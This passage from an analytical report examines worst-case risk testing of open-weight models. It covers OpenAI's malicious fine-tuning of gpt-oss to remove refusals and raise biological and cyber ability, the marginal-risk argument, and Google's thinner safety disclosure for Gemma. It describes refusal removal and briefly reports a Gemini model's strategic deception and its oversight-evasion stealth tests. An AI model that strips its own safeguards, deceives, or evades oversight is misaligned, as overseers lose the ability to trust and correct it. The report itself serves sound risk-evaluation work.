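### Why the cyber training changed little

For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges. These are puzzles in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. OpenAI kept the professional-level challenges out of training to use as a test. It also blocked websites that contained solutions, and saw no cases of the model using its browser to cheat.

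The tuned model's score on the professional challenges rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error. In the paper, every version of gpt-oss scored below o3 on every cyber test. In the model card, the tuned model came within 3 percentage points of o3 on the professional challenges, and OpenAI calls the two comparable.

A harder test used five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker has to find weaknesses and combine several steps to reach a goal. No model, including o3, solved any of them unaided. The paper suggests that models had some success when OpenAI gave them hints, but the model card states that no model solved a range even with hints.

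Wallace and colleagues give several reasons for the small improvement. Before any malicious fine-tuning, gpt-oss answered every request in the cyber tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing helped little, since the tuned model did not browse in 74% of its attempts and found useful information that way in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools, or abandoning a promising approach too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on that kind of work.

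The team also tried imitation of successful solutions and several ways of choosing among multiple attempts, but none raised the score by more than four percentage points.

An attacker can also simply keep trying. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. OpenAI fitted its results to this formula:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and α describes how much repeated attempts resemble one another. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If it is lower, a model that fails once tends to fail again for the same reason, so extra attempts help less. For example, if p is 5%, the model would need about 27 independent attempts to reach a 75% chance of success, but about 730 if α is 0.5.

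OpenAI extrapolated from its fitted curve to estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional challenges. The team itself calls this extrapolation naive, so the exact number deserves little weight. How much a need for hundreds of attempts would hinder an attacker depends on the target. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on their own computer can fail hundreds of times without being noticed, but hundreds of failed attacks on a live network are much more likely to alert its defenders.

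OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models in biology, but only with o3 in cybersecurity. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later published cybersecurity scores for gpt-oss without malicious fine-tuning. On Cybench, a collection of capture-the-flag challenges, gpt-oss scored 49.5 and DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 35.5. On CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on known flaws in web applications, they scored 42.2 and 36.0. So gpt-oss, though well below High, may have added more to the cyber abilities of open models than readers of OpenAI's report would expect.

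### The delay and the release decision

OpenAI originally planned to release an open model in early summer 2025. Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* (2025) reports that Altman postponed the June launch because of "something unexpected and quite amazing". This wording suggests that the delay was due to a research result rather than a safety problem.

The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reports that Altman announced the second delay about a week before the new launch date because OpenAI needed more time for safety tests, especially in high-risk areas. In his 11 July post, quoted by Gizmodo (2025), he explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back".

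OpenAI released gpt-oss 25 days after Altman's post. Its Safety Advisory Group had concluded that the model did not reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity even after malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI had also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the testing, and their results supported that conclusion.

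Wallace and colleagues wrote that their results "contributed to our decision to release the model", and that the final judgement was also based on threat models, safeguards and other evidence. Their abstract of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, makes the narrower claim that the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited, and does not mention the decision.

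### What the test could have missed

On the day of the release, Infosecurity Magazine (2025) quoted Wallace describing the test as an estimate of a rough "upper bound" on the harm adversaries could cause. The model card treats the cyber scores as probable lower bounds, as OpenAI's framework does with any round of testing. Both descriptions make sense as answers to different questions. The test gives an upper bound only if no attacker does better than OpenAI did in a few weeks or months of work, and nobody can guarantee that for a model that will circulate for years.

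Wallace and colleagues list several ways others might improve on their results. Their training data was fairly small and missed some skills. For example, the cyber material had many cryptography puzzles but no previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model simple tools, although earlier research had found that models did better when they could keep track of a long task or divide it among several agents. They relied on reinforcement learning, which mostly improves how a model uses what it already knows. Further training on large amounts of text could also add knowledge.

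The biology tests have a different weakness, which is that most of them use harmless questions in place of the difficult steps in making a weapon, while OpenAI's definition of High concerns whether a model would give a novice meaningful help. A model that scores well could still be of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory, and a modest score doesn't rule out the model helping a novice past the one step holding them back. Measuring that help directly would require a study comparing people with and without the model.

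gpt-oss also handles only text. OpenAI argues that this limits its usefulness in laboratory work, where a person often needs to show the model what they are seeing. This is a reasonable point about the model alone, though an attacker could use a different model to describe images.

Test scores also don't measure how easy a model is to use or how many people adopt it. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a model that is easier to run or fine-tune could add more risk than its scores suggest. Adoption can also differ widely between models. For example, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a later Chinese model, had less than 5% as many Hugging Face downloads after a month as gpt-oss had at the same point.

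### What outside reviewers could examine

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method. It gave them an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and held a one-hour question session with the researchers. According to the model card, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as high urgency.

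METR has published its own account, which a non-disclosure agreement required it to send to OpenAI for approval. METR made 17 of the recommendations and marked six as urgent. It did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights, and it did not try to assess the model's abilities fully.

The timing also limited the review. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. A laboratory trial with novices would hardly have fit that schedule. The preliminary results METR saw came from o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model on which the company first tried malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss after receiving the reviewers' comments, and METR then checked the published paper to see what had changed.

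Some substantial changes involved ProtocolQA, which particularly concerned METR. OpenAI's o3 had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests, so ProtocolQA was the main evidence that o3 was below High. If gpt-oss had passed it, the argument for release would have been much weaker. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, so OpenAI fixed it and ran all the models again. It also added the training on errors in laboratory procedures to give the model a fair chance of doing well. OpenAI used TroubleshootingBench, whose procedures are unpublished, as a second check on the same skill.

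OpenAI rejected three urgent recommendations. The first was to use a more elaborate method of choosing among multiple attempts on every test. OpenAI expected little gain from this. The second was to drop ProtocolQA from the High assessment because it covers laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that removing it would leave a major gap. The third was to measure how much an open model could add to a hosted one by answering the questions that the hosted model refused. OpenAI replied that its hosted models refused almost none of the harmless stand-in questions, so the exercise would reveal little about real malicious tasks.

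METR writes that OpenAI reported adopting nine of its 17 recommendations, but METR's own table adds up to eight: five of seven on drawing out the model's abilities, two of six on additional tests, one of three requests for information, and zero of one on safeguards. The ninth may be a request for clear criteria for High, which METR counted as only partly addressed.

### The unpublished thresholds for High

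METR's main remaining objection is also that OpenAI has defined High in words but has not said publicly which test results would place a model at that level. OpenAI has not stated which expert baselines a model would have to beat, or why it chose them.

On the tacit-knowledge test in the model card, for example, every model OpenAI tested scored above 63%, the score of a strong individual expert, but none scored above 80%, the score for the experts' most common answers. Whether gpt-oss passed therefore depends on which score is the standard. A reader cannot tell from the published documents how much either result would count towards High.

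When METR first asked for clear criteria, OpenAI said it decides through a holistic process that weighs test results, threat models and available safeguards. METR raised the matter again after the paper came out, and OpenAI replied that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. Pre-registering a threshold means setting it before seeing the results, so that nobody can change it afterwards to get the answer they want. OpenAI did not tell METR what the thresholds were, how it had chosen them, or how the pre-registration worked.

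OpenAI has a fair argument for some discretion. No set of written questions captures everything that matters about a dangerous ability, and a fixed pass mark could force a bad decision if a test turns out to be flawed, as an early version of ProtocolQA did. But discretion is hard to check when the company exercising it also wants to release the model. As a compromise, METR suggests that OpenAI could update its thresholds regularly, as long as it shares each update with the public or outside reviewers before running the tests. OpenAI could then improve its tests, and outsiders could still check the standard.

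METR disclosed one material edit that OpenAI requested. In its draft discussion of the criteria for High, METR had mentioned differences between the early and published versions of OpenAI's paper. It removed the reference because OpenAI considers its drafts confidential. METR states that the approval process did not change its conclusions, but the edit did affect its discussion of the criteria, a subject on which it was asking for more openness.

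Other critics make broader versions of this complaint. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that OpenAI's approach depends on the company's internal frameworks, and that developers have no shared standard for deciding what to release. The Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, argues that developers measure safety privately against their own standards. It proposes public tests of how well a model resists the removal of its refusals. OpenAI instead assumed that the refusals would be removed, and tested what the model could do without them.

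### Repeats of the test since 2025

OpenAI does not appear to have published a second malicious fine-tuning study of an open-weight model, and it has had little occasion to do so. Its main later open-weight release was gpt-oss-safeguard, which sorts content for safety purposes and comes in the same two sizes as gpt-oss, according to heise online's *OpenAI Releases New Open-Weight Reasoning Model*. OpenAI made it by fine-tuning gpt-oss, so the new model probably added little dangerous ability to what people could already download.

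The closest published successor to OpenAI's test seems to be from Thinking Machines, an American AI company that released an open-weight model called Inkling on 15 July 2026. Inkling has the same Apache 2.0 licence as gpt-oss, according to its *Inkling Model Card* (2026). The company fine-tuned Inkling and a smaller version to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on weapons-related and cyber tasks. Thinking Machines reports in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that the altered models gave no new help and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. It credits OpenAI with the framework for this kind of testing.

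As published, the Inkling study is less demanding than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines describes removing refusals but not separately training the models to raise their dangerous abilities, and it gives no scores, so readers can't tell how close the altered models came to any threshold. OpenAI's results suggest that removing refusals accounts for a good part of the worst case in biology, so a test limited to this step is still useful. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release, and one of them, FAR.AI, covered weapons and cyber.

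On the day of the release, OpenAI opened a public contest with a $500,000 prize fund to find flaws in the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. The contest focused on flaws such as deception and cheating on tasks. It examined how the released model misbehaves and did not repeat the worst-case test.

Transformer reports that hundreds of "abliterated" versions of gpt-oss, whose makers removed the model's refusals, have appeared since its release. This confirms OpenAI's assumption that refusal training would not last. It is little evidence about the second stage of OpenAI's test, which tried to raise the model's biological and cyber abilities, because removing refusals does not necessarily add any ability. No independent group appears to have published a full attempt to raise those abilities in the way OpenAI did.

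Research on other models suggests that the potential harm from an open model can increase after its release. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) found that open models improved on dangerous chemistry tasks after training on answers from a hosted model that had safeguards. If this holds more widely, attackers could make the same downloaded weights more dangerous as hosted models improve. OpenAI used material from its own models in parts of its test, but it had only the models available in 2025.

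Those models are now well behind the newest ones. SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5, a hosted OpenAI model, in April 2026 and found that they beat every human expert score on its written biology tests. OpenAI has since rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity. Open-weight models have improved too. TechInformed reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, completed a simulated attack on a company network in a government evaluation. No model in OpenAI's 2025 test had completed a cyber range on its own, though the results are not directly comparable because the simulations were different. CAISI found that Kimi K3 was still worse than the strongest models at developing attacks and never achieved the most severe kind, which lets an attacker run any code on the target.

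Wallace and colleagues warned that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach High capability, and that developers would then need new methods to keep releasing weights safely.

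## Judging a release against models already available

OpenAI asked whether the most dangerous version of gpt-oss it could make reached High, and whether publishing it would significantly advance what open-weight models could already do in biology. The first question concerns absolute risk and the second concerns marginal risk, so a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

### Absolute and marginal risk

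Absolute risk is the total risk a model poses, whatever else is available. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. If H stands for the harm a society should expect from misuse, given the tools people can get, then:

absolute risk = H(new model alone) − H(no AI models)

marginal risk = H(existing tools + new model) − H(existing tools)

If two developers publish equally capable models a week apart, the models have the same absolute risk, but the later one has a marginal risk close to zero because anyone who wanted to misuse it could already have used the earlier one.

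OpenAI's and Google's capability thresholds for biology are closer to measuring absolute risk than marginal risk, because each uses a fixed baseline without modern chatbots. The baseline for marginal risk rises with every strong release.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines marginal risk as the risk from deliberate misuse that an open model adds beyond closed models or older technologies such as web search. Much of the current debate uses this definition. Several of the paper's 25 authors worked at organisations that publish or promote open models, including Meta and Hugging Face.

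Whether an open release appears to add risk can depend on what it is compared with. Almost any capable model offers some help beyond web search. An open model rarely adds ability beyond the best hosted model, but the hosted model comes with filters and account bans that a downloaded one lacks. Other open models are therefore the fairest comparison for an open release.

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps that Kapoor and colleagues recommend: specify the threat, assess the existing risk, assess the existing defences, give evidence of the added (marginal) risk, assess how hard it would be to defend against, and state the assumptions. They surveyed research on seven kinds of misuse and found that most studies did not clearly assess marginal risk. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is much stronger on the threat and the evidence of added ability, but has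 little on defences.

### Why marginal risk matters more for open weights

Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in its earlier releases, because OpenAI would have no meaningful way to intervene after publishing the weights, even if it had underestimated the added risk.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are out. A developer that is unsure about a model can therefore keep both options by waiting.

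The same permanence applies to rivals' open models. OpenAI could therefore assume that attackers would have DeepSeek's model whether or not it published gpt-oss.

The permanence of an open-weight release is a good reason to pay close attention to marginal risk, but it doesn't justify ignoring absolute risk, which is just as permanent.

### The models OpenAI compared with gpt-oss

At first, OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, which came out on 28 May 2025. SecureBio also used R1-0528 in its outside assessment because it was the most capable open-weight baseline at the time. The maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss generally beat R1-0528, so at that stage gpt-oss seemed likely to add at least a little to what open models could do in biology.

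Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through the testing, and OpenAI added them to the comparison. It found both competitive with the tuned gpt-oss, and no open model was consistently ahead. Because two other companies had published their models' weights, the marginal risk of gpt-oss had fallen, though its absolute risk had not changed. SecureBio had already finished its analysis, so this part of the case depends on OpenAI's own tests.

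OpenAI did not maliciously fine-tune the rival models or always give them the same tools as gpt-oss. On the long written questions, for example, the three rivals could not browse the web as gpt-oss could, but OpenAI did use prompts designed to get past their refusals. It also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a search product apparently based on DeepSeek R1, to estimate how much browsing might help an open model.

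The comparison therefore tested gpt-oss at its worst case but its rivals at less than theirs, which overstates how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. If the tuned gpt-oss led a rival by four points, and the same tuning would have added three points to the rival, the true lead would be one point. Wallace and colleagues expected most differences in setup to favour their own model. This error makes a decision about marginal risk more cautious, and gpt-oss and its rivals still had close results.

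The same shortcut is less reassuring about absolute risk, which can already be high even when a release adds almost nothing to it. If the rivals' worst case was higher than OpenAI measured, the open models already available were closer to a dangerous level than the results suggest. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that on OpenAI's test of tacit knowledge, the best open and closed models all scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance.

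### The argument for judging releases by marginal risk

The case for the standard has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People who want to cause harm can already get the existing open models, and nobody can take those models back.
2. Someone planning harm will use whichever available model helps most.
3. Withholding a new model therefore prevents only the harm it would add beyond the existing ones.
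4. Publishing the model has benefits for research, competition and privacy, which withholding it would give up.
5. A developer should therefore publish when those benefits outweigh the added harm.

Existing open models will almost certainly stay available, but attackers may not choose the most capable one, because price and convenience matter too. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, estimated that one long run of a simulated cyberattack cost $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was weaker on that test. A cheaper but weaker model could therefore add marginal risk by enabling attackers who could not afford a better one.

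Withholding a model can prevent more than the harm that model would add, because it also affects other developers. Each published model becomes part of the baseline for judging the next one, so a release that adds little harm itself can make another developer's later release easier to justify.

### How small steps can reach a danger line

The main objection is that risk can build up as the baseline moves. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, warns of a "boiling frog" scenario in which many small increases in risk, each acceptable alone, lead to the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology.

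Suppose that, on a scale of dangerous ability, the danger line is at 60 and the best open model scores 45. Every developer follows a rule that allows the release of any model scoring less than 5 points above the best open model. Five developers then each publish a model that beats the previous best by 3 points, so the scores are 48, 51, 54, 57 and 60. The last model reaches the danger line even though no developer broke the rule.

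An absolute rule against releasing models at 60 or above would have stopped the fifth release. A developer could also keep comparing new models with existing ones but fix the baseline at the original 45. With a total allowance of 10 points, that rule would already have stopped the release at 57.

Real scores follow a similar pattern. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines benchmark results into a single measure of general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The table shows five open-weight models from Epoch AI's data.

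| Model | Released | ECI score | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | 142.2 | 139.2–148.2 |
| Qwen 3 Thinking | 25 July 2025 | 145.8 | 142.3–153.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | 143.3–152.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | 145.1–154.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 |

Each model scores less than four points above the one before, and each range overlaps with the next, so every developer could have argued that its model was not clearly better than what people already had. But the total rise is more than nine points, and the ranges of the first and last models do not overlap. The index measures general ability, not how much more dangerous open models became. On this index, gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8, slightly below DeepSeek R1-0528, which supports OpenAI's view that its release was not a large step.

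Wallace and colleagues give the same warning about their own method. They write that developers should also consider absolute risk, because a series of open releases could "progressively push the frontier to high or critical levels" without any single large jump. They also report that some of their tests have margins of error several percentage points wide, so a real 3-point increase could easily go undetected.

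### Replies to the objection

Defenders of the marginal-risk approach reply that the danger line can move. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that stronger defences and a more resilient society could keep marginal risk low even as models improve, and Kapoor and colleagues expect the risk to change as defences do. In the invented example, better defences might raise the line from 60 to 70, leaving the fifth model 10 points below it.

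This reply depends on how good the defences are. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users, so an attacker with an open model could have exploited the flaws before the update arrived.

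Another reply is that the objection wrongly equates risk with test scores. If 60 is the point where a model becomes useful for making a weapon, then moving from 57 to 60 adds far more expected harm than moving from 45 to 48. A correct estimate of marginal risk would include that harm and rule out the fifth release. I find this convincing as a point about the definition of marginal risk, but it doesn't help much in practice. A developer would have to know where that point is, which means assessing absolute risk anyway.

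There is also a case against relying on absolute limits alone. If a model that exceeds the limit is already public, a strict limit would make a careful developer withhold an equivalent model. The benefits of releasing it would be lost, while attackers could still use the public one.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The baseline for an open release depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months in October 2025. In May 2026 it reported an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its Epoch Capabilities Index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, found a similar lag of 4.4 months in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), using METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

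In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on the index he used. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337, a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

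By this measure, the Chinese and American leaders are about three months apart. An American company could therefore publish a model well above Ergo and still argue that the model's marginal risk is small because Kimi K3.1 Pro is already available.

That argument would need evidence from tests of dangerous abilities, where the gap can differ. For example, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so its general score may overstate how much cyber help people can already get from it. AISI found in July that leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind in cybersecurity, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. In October, Barry estimated the lag for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, with GLM-5.3 as the top open model.

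A large difference in ability can look small when it is expressed as a lag in months. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a test of whether models can build a complete attack from a known flaw. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top US models averaged 76.2%.

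The comparison also depends on whether the tests are public or private. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones. A likely reason is that public questions end up in training data. A developer that uses public tests may therefore overrate existing open models and underrate what its own release would add. OpenAI's decision not to fine-tune rival models would have the opposite effect.

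OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity in September 2026. If the lag of six to seven months held, an open-weight model would match it in about March or April 2027. This is a rough extrapolation, and AISI cautions that its measurements don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

### When a rival's open model passes the threshold

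Once someone publishes a model above a danger threshold, a developer that considers only marginal risk may publish any model that isn't more capable, cheaper or easier to misuse than that one. It could also publish a slightly better model, and small improvements would then continue from above the threshold. OpenAI's and Google's frameworks both allow them to take a rival's release into account, though OpenAI must first confirm that the rival's model has reached the threshold.

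That requirement changes the developer's incentives. With gpt-oss, testing the rivals lightly only made OpenAI's own model look worse by comparison. A company that wanted to justify its release by pointing to a rival's would have a reason to test the rival's model as hard as possible, and might be less eager to test its own as hard. An outside group that gave both models the same fine-tuning and tools would be a better judge.

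Cybersecurity may already have reached this point. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026), who defends open models, argues that GLM-5.3 has matched Claude Mythos, whose hacking ability Anthropic warned about in April 2026. A few weeks earlier, he had written that more than a month after GLM-5.3's release there was little public evidence of much change, and that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had been open.

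A wave of critical software flaws that people called "Black October" followed. Lambert largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it, and said "fine" understated the disruption for anyone who had not expected a turbulent period. The wave is ambiguous evidence, since defenders can also fix a flaw once it is disclosed. A few weeks without incidents are also weak evidence, because attackers will have access to the weights for years.

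Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, helped write the November 2026 framework by Tse and colleagues. They argue that developers should require extra precautions at lower capability levels for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because an open model has few other protections. In the invented example, a trigger at 55 would have led the fourth developer to stop and reconsider at 57, still 3 points below the danger line.

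## How Google separates Gemma from Gemini

Google limits what it gives away mainly by keeping its open models small. It publishes Gemma 4 in five sizes, the largest with 31 billion weights, and does not publish the weights of its main Gemini models. Google says that both families go through the same safety evaluations. It has published detailed results on dangerous capabilities for Gemini, but none for Gemma 4.

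### What the two families share

Gemma 4 comes from the research behind Gemini 3 and shares Gemini's tokenizer, the component that cuts text into the pieces a model processes.

Google applies the same content policies to Gemma as to its other generative models. These policies are meant to prevent child sexual abuse material, dangerous content such as instructions for real-world harm, sexually explicit content, hate speech, and harassment. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, Google filtered the training data and then trained the models to follow the policies.

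Google also published a model without that last step. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemma 4 lists an instruction-tuned variant, which is trained to answer requests and refuse some of them, and a pre-trained variant, which is the model before that stage and so has had little or no refusal training. The pre-trained variant is less convenient because it continues a text instead of answering a question, but someone who wants a model without refusals can start there and train it to follow instructions.

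### How far Gemma trails Gemini

Gemma 4 models range from 2.3 billion to 31 billion weights, also called parameters. The lower figure excludes some large lookup tables, which bring the smallest model to 5.1 billion. The largest model is 64 gigabytes at full precision, but Google also publishes a compressed version of 19.2 gigabytes, which fits on a high-end gaming graphics card. The smallest compressed version takes up less than one gigabyte. Google does not disclose the size of its main Gemini models.

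In the technical report, Google compares Gemma 4 with Gemma 3 and with other companies' models, but not with Gemini. The scores Google has reported separately for Gemini are clearly higher. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, the largest Gemma 4 model scored 84.3%. Google reported 91.9% for Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, and 94.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which it was selling when Gemma 4 came out. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of expert questions, Gemma scored 19.5% without tools, and the two Gemini models scored 37.5% and 44.4%.

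The gap looks smaller in ordinary conversation. On Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one, the largest Gemma had a rating of 1451 in June 2026, while the top closed model, Claude Fable 5, had 1508. Under the standard Elo formula, a model that trails another by 57 points should win about 42% of their comparisons. Arena ratings measure which answers people like, so they are weak evidence about dangerous abilities.

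Gemma's abilities can improve even if its models stay small. The largest Gemma 3 model, with 27 billion weights, scored 42.4% on GPQA Diamond. A Gemma 4 model of nearly the same size doubled that score, and the smallest Gemma 4 model scored 43.4%. Part of the gain comes from a new mode in which the model reasons at length before answering. If the next generation improves as much, a model with 31 billion weights could have abilities that Google now offers only through Gemini, and a rule based on size alone would not account for the change.

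### What "the same rigorous safety evaluations" could mean

In both the technical report and the model card, Google states that Gemma 4 "undergoes the same rigorous safety evaluations" as Gemini. The claim has the most support for ordinary content safety, where Google describes automated and human tests covering the five policy areas. It reports "minimal policy violations" at every model size, major improvements over earlier Gemma models, and few refusals of harmless requests.

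Google does not report how many prompts it used, how often Gemma broke a policy, or whether Gemini would have done better on the same prompts.

On severe harm, such as help with biological weapons, Google writes only that it balances development speed with "targeted safety testing" while upholding the commitments in its Frontier Safety Framework. Those commitments may not require much for Gemma. In the framework, Google promises a full assessment of dangerous capabilities before it first releases a new frontier model, but Google DeepMind uses "frontier" only for its most powerful models, which do not include Gemma 4.

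Google says it may run a lighter check on models behind the frontier to decide whether they need the full assessment. The check can use a model's origin, size and general benchmark scores. The current version of the framework dates from two weeks after the first Gemma 4 scores on Google's product page, but the previous version also required the full tests only for new frontier models.

Google could therefore have kept every promise in its framework without running the full tests on Gemma. It may also have run them and not published the results. The phrase "the same rigorous safety evaluations" suggests that it ran them, but the published evidence is consistent with both possibilities.

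On the product page, Google DeepMind makes the narrower claim that Gemma goes through the same "infrastructure security protocols" as its proprietary models. Such protocols can protect a model from theft or tampering before release, but they do not test what the model can help someone do.

### Published results for Gemma 4 and Gemini 3 Pro

The safety section of the Gemma 4 report is roughly 600 words long. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) is 25 pages long and covers only severe risks. The table compares what Google published about those risks in the two reports and the Gemma model card.

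| Subject | Gemma 4 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons | No result | Critical Capability Level (CCL) not reached; written tests and expert attempts to extract help |
| Cyberattacks | No result | CCL not reached, but alert threshold met; solved 11 of 12 hard challenges and none of 13 harder ones |
| Harmful manipulation | No result | CCL not reached; study with 610 people |
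| Automating AI research | No result | CCLs not reached; score well below the alert threshold |
| Evading human oversight | No result | CCLs not reached; passed 1 of 4 stealth tests and 3 of 11 tests of awareness of its own situation |
| Testing by outside groups | None described | In all five areas, mostly by groups Google does not name |
| Malicious fine-tuning | No result | No result |

The cyber results are the most informative because they show how close Gemini 3 Pro was to the CCL. Google developed two sets of hacking challenges with an outside company. The first set tests single steps, such as writing an attack for a known flaw. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, which put it above the alert threshold. The second set requires a complete attack with several stages, and Gemini 3 Pro could not finish any of them. Google concluded from this second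 result that the model was below the CCL.

In biology and chemistry, experts tried to get Gemini's help with each stage of an attack and compared its answers with what they could find on the web. Google concluded that Gemini mostly saved them time, because its answers lacked the detail an attacker with few resources would need. Google also considered early results from a laboratory trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which measured whether language models helped novices with practical work. The trial used the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, but unlike OpenAI's written tests of gpt-oss, it tested human performance directly.

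In the manipulation test, some participants talked with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, while others read flashcards with common arguments. Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than the flashcards on most measures, but not significantly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro had.

Outside testers evaluated a similar, earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro. Google does not name most of them, so readers cannot judge their independence or expertise. Google did publish some unflattering findings, including the model's substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances, but it judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was still poor at avoiding detection.

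Google has continued to report on later Gemini models. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' published documents, reproduces a passage from the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card. In it, Google reports that the model has better cyber skills than Gemini 3 Pro, and that it again met the alert threshold but again did not reach the CCL. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages, with separate sections on outside testing for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, and on resistance to jailbreaks.

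Google does not appear to have published a CCL finding for Gemma 4, an outside review of its dangerous capabilities, or any result for a maliciously fine-tuned copy.

### Whether Gemini's results can vouch for Gemma

Google could argue that Gemma 4 needs no full assessment because Gemini 3 Pro is more capable and stayed below every CCL. Google does not make this argument in the Gemma report, but it is reasonable, because a smaller model with much the same origins and lower scores will probably be less useful to an attacker.

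The argument is weaker than it looks because the Gemini finding concerns a model whose weights outsiders cannot change. Google gave Gemini 3 Pro web search, programming tools and up to 75 attempts at each hacking challenge. It does not describe any attempt to fine-tune the model for harm or say whether it removed the model's refusals before testing. OpenAI found that removing refusals and adding web browsing accounted for most of gpt-oss's gain in biology. Running exactly the same tests on Gemma and Gemini would therefore leave out the attack that matters most for Gemma, in which outsiders change its weights.

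Google could also protect Gemini in ways that it could not protect a model people download. Although Gemini 3 Pro reached no CCL, Google launched it with extra protections against cyber and CBRN misuse. The guardrails Google describes include filters on users' requests. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, at first came so close to the CBRN level that Google could not rule out that the model had reached it. In such cases, Google's policy is to apply safeguards as if the model had reached the level, but this would achieve much less for an open model.

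Google can also limit a hosted model to selected users at first. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reports that Google first gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program. When Google releases a Gemma model for public download, attackers and defenders get the same access on the same day.

Gemma 4 also lacks a limitation that OpenAI cited in favour of gpt-oss, which handles only text. Every Gemma 4 model accepts images.

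None of this makes it likely that Gemma 4 is near a CCL. Several much larger open-weight models ranked above it on Arena in June 2026, so its marginal risk was probably small. But this is based on general scores, and a published fine-tuning test would be much better evidence. In the chart on Google's product page, the largest Gemma leads gpt-oss-120b by 97 Arena points, which corresponds to being preferred in about 64% of comparisons. Yet Google released it with far less public evidence about its worst-case risks than there is for gpt-oss.

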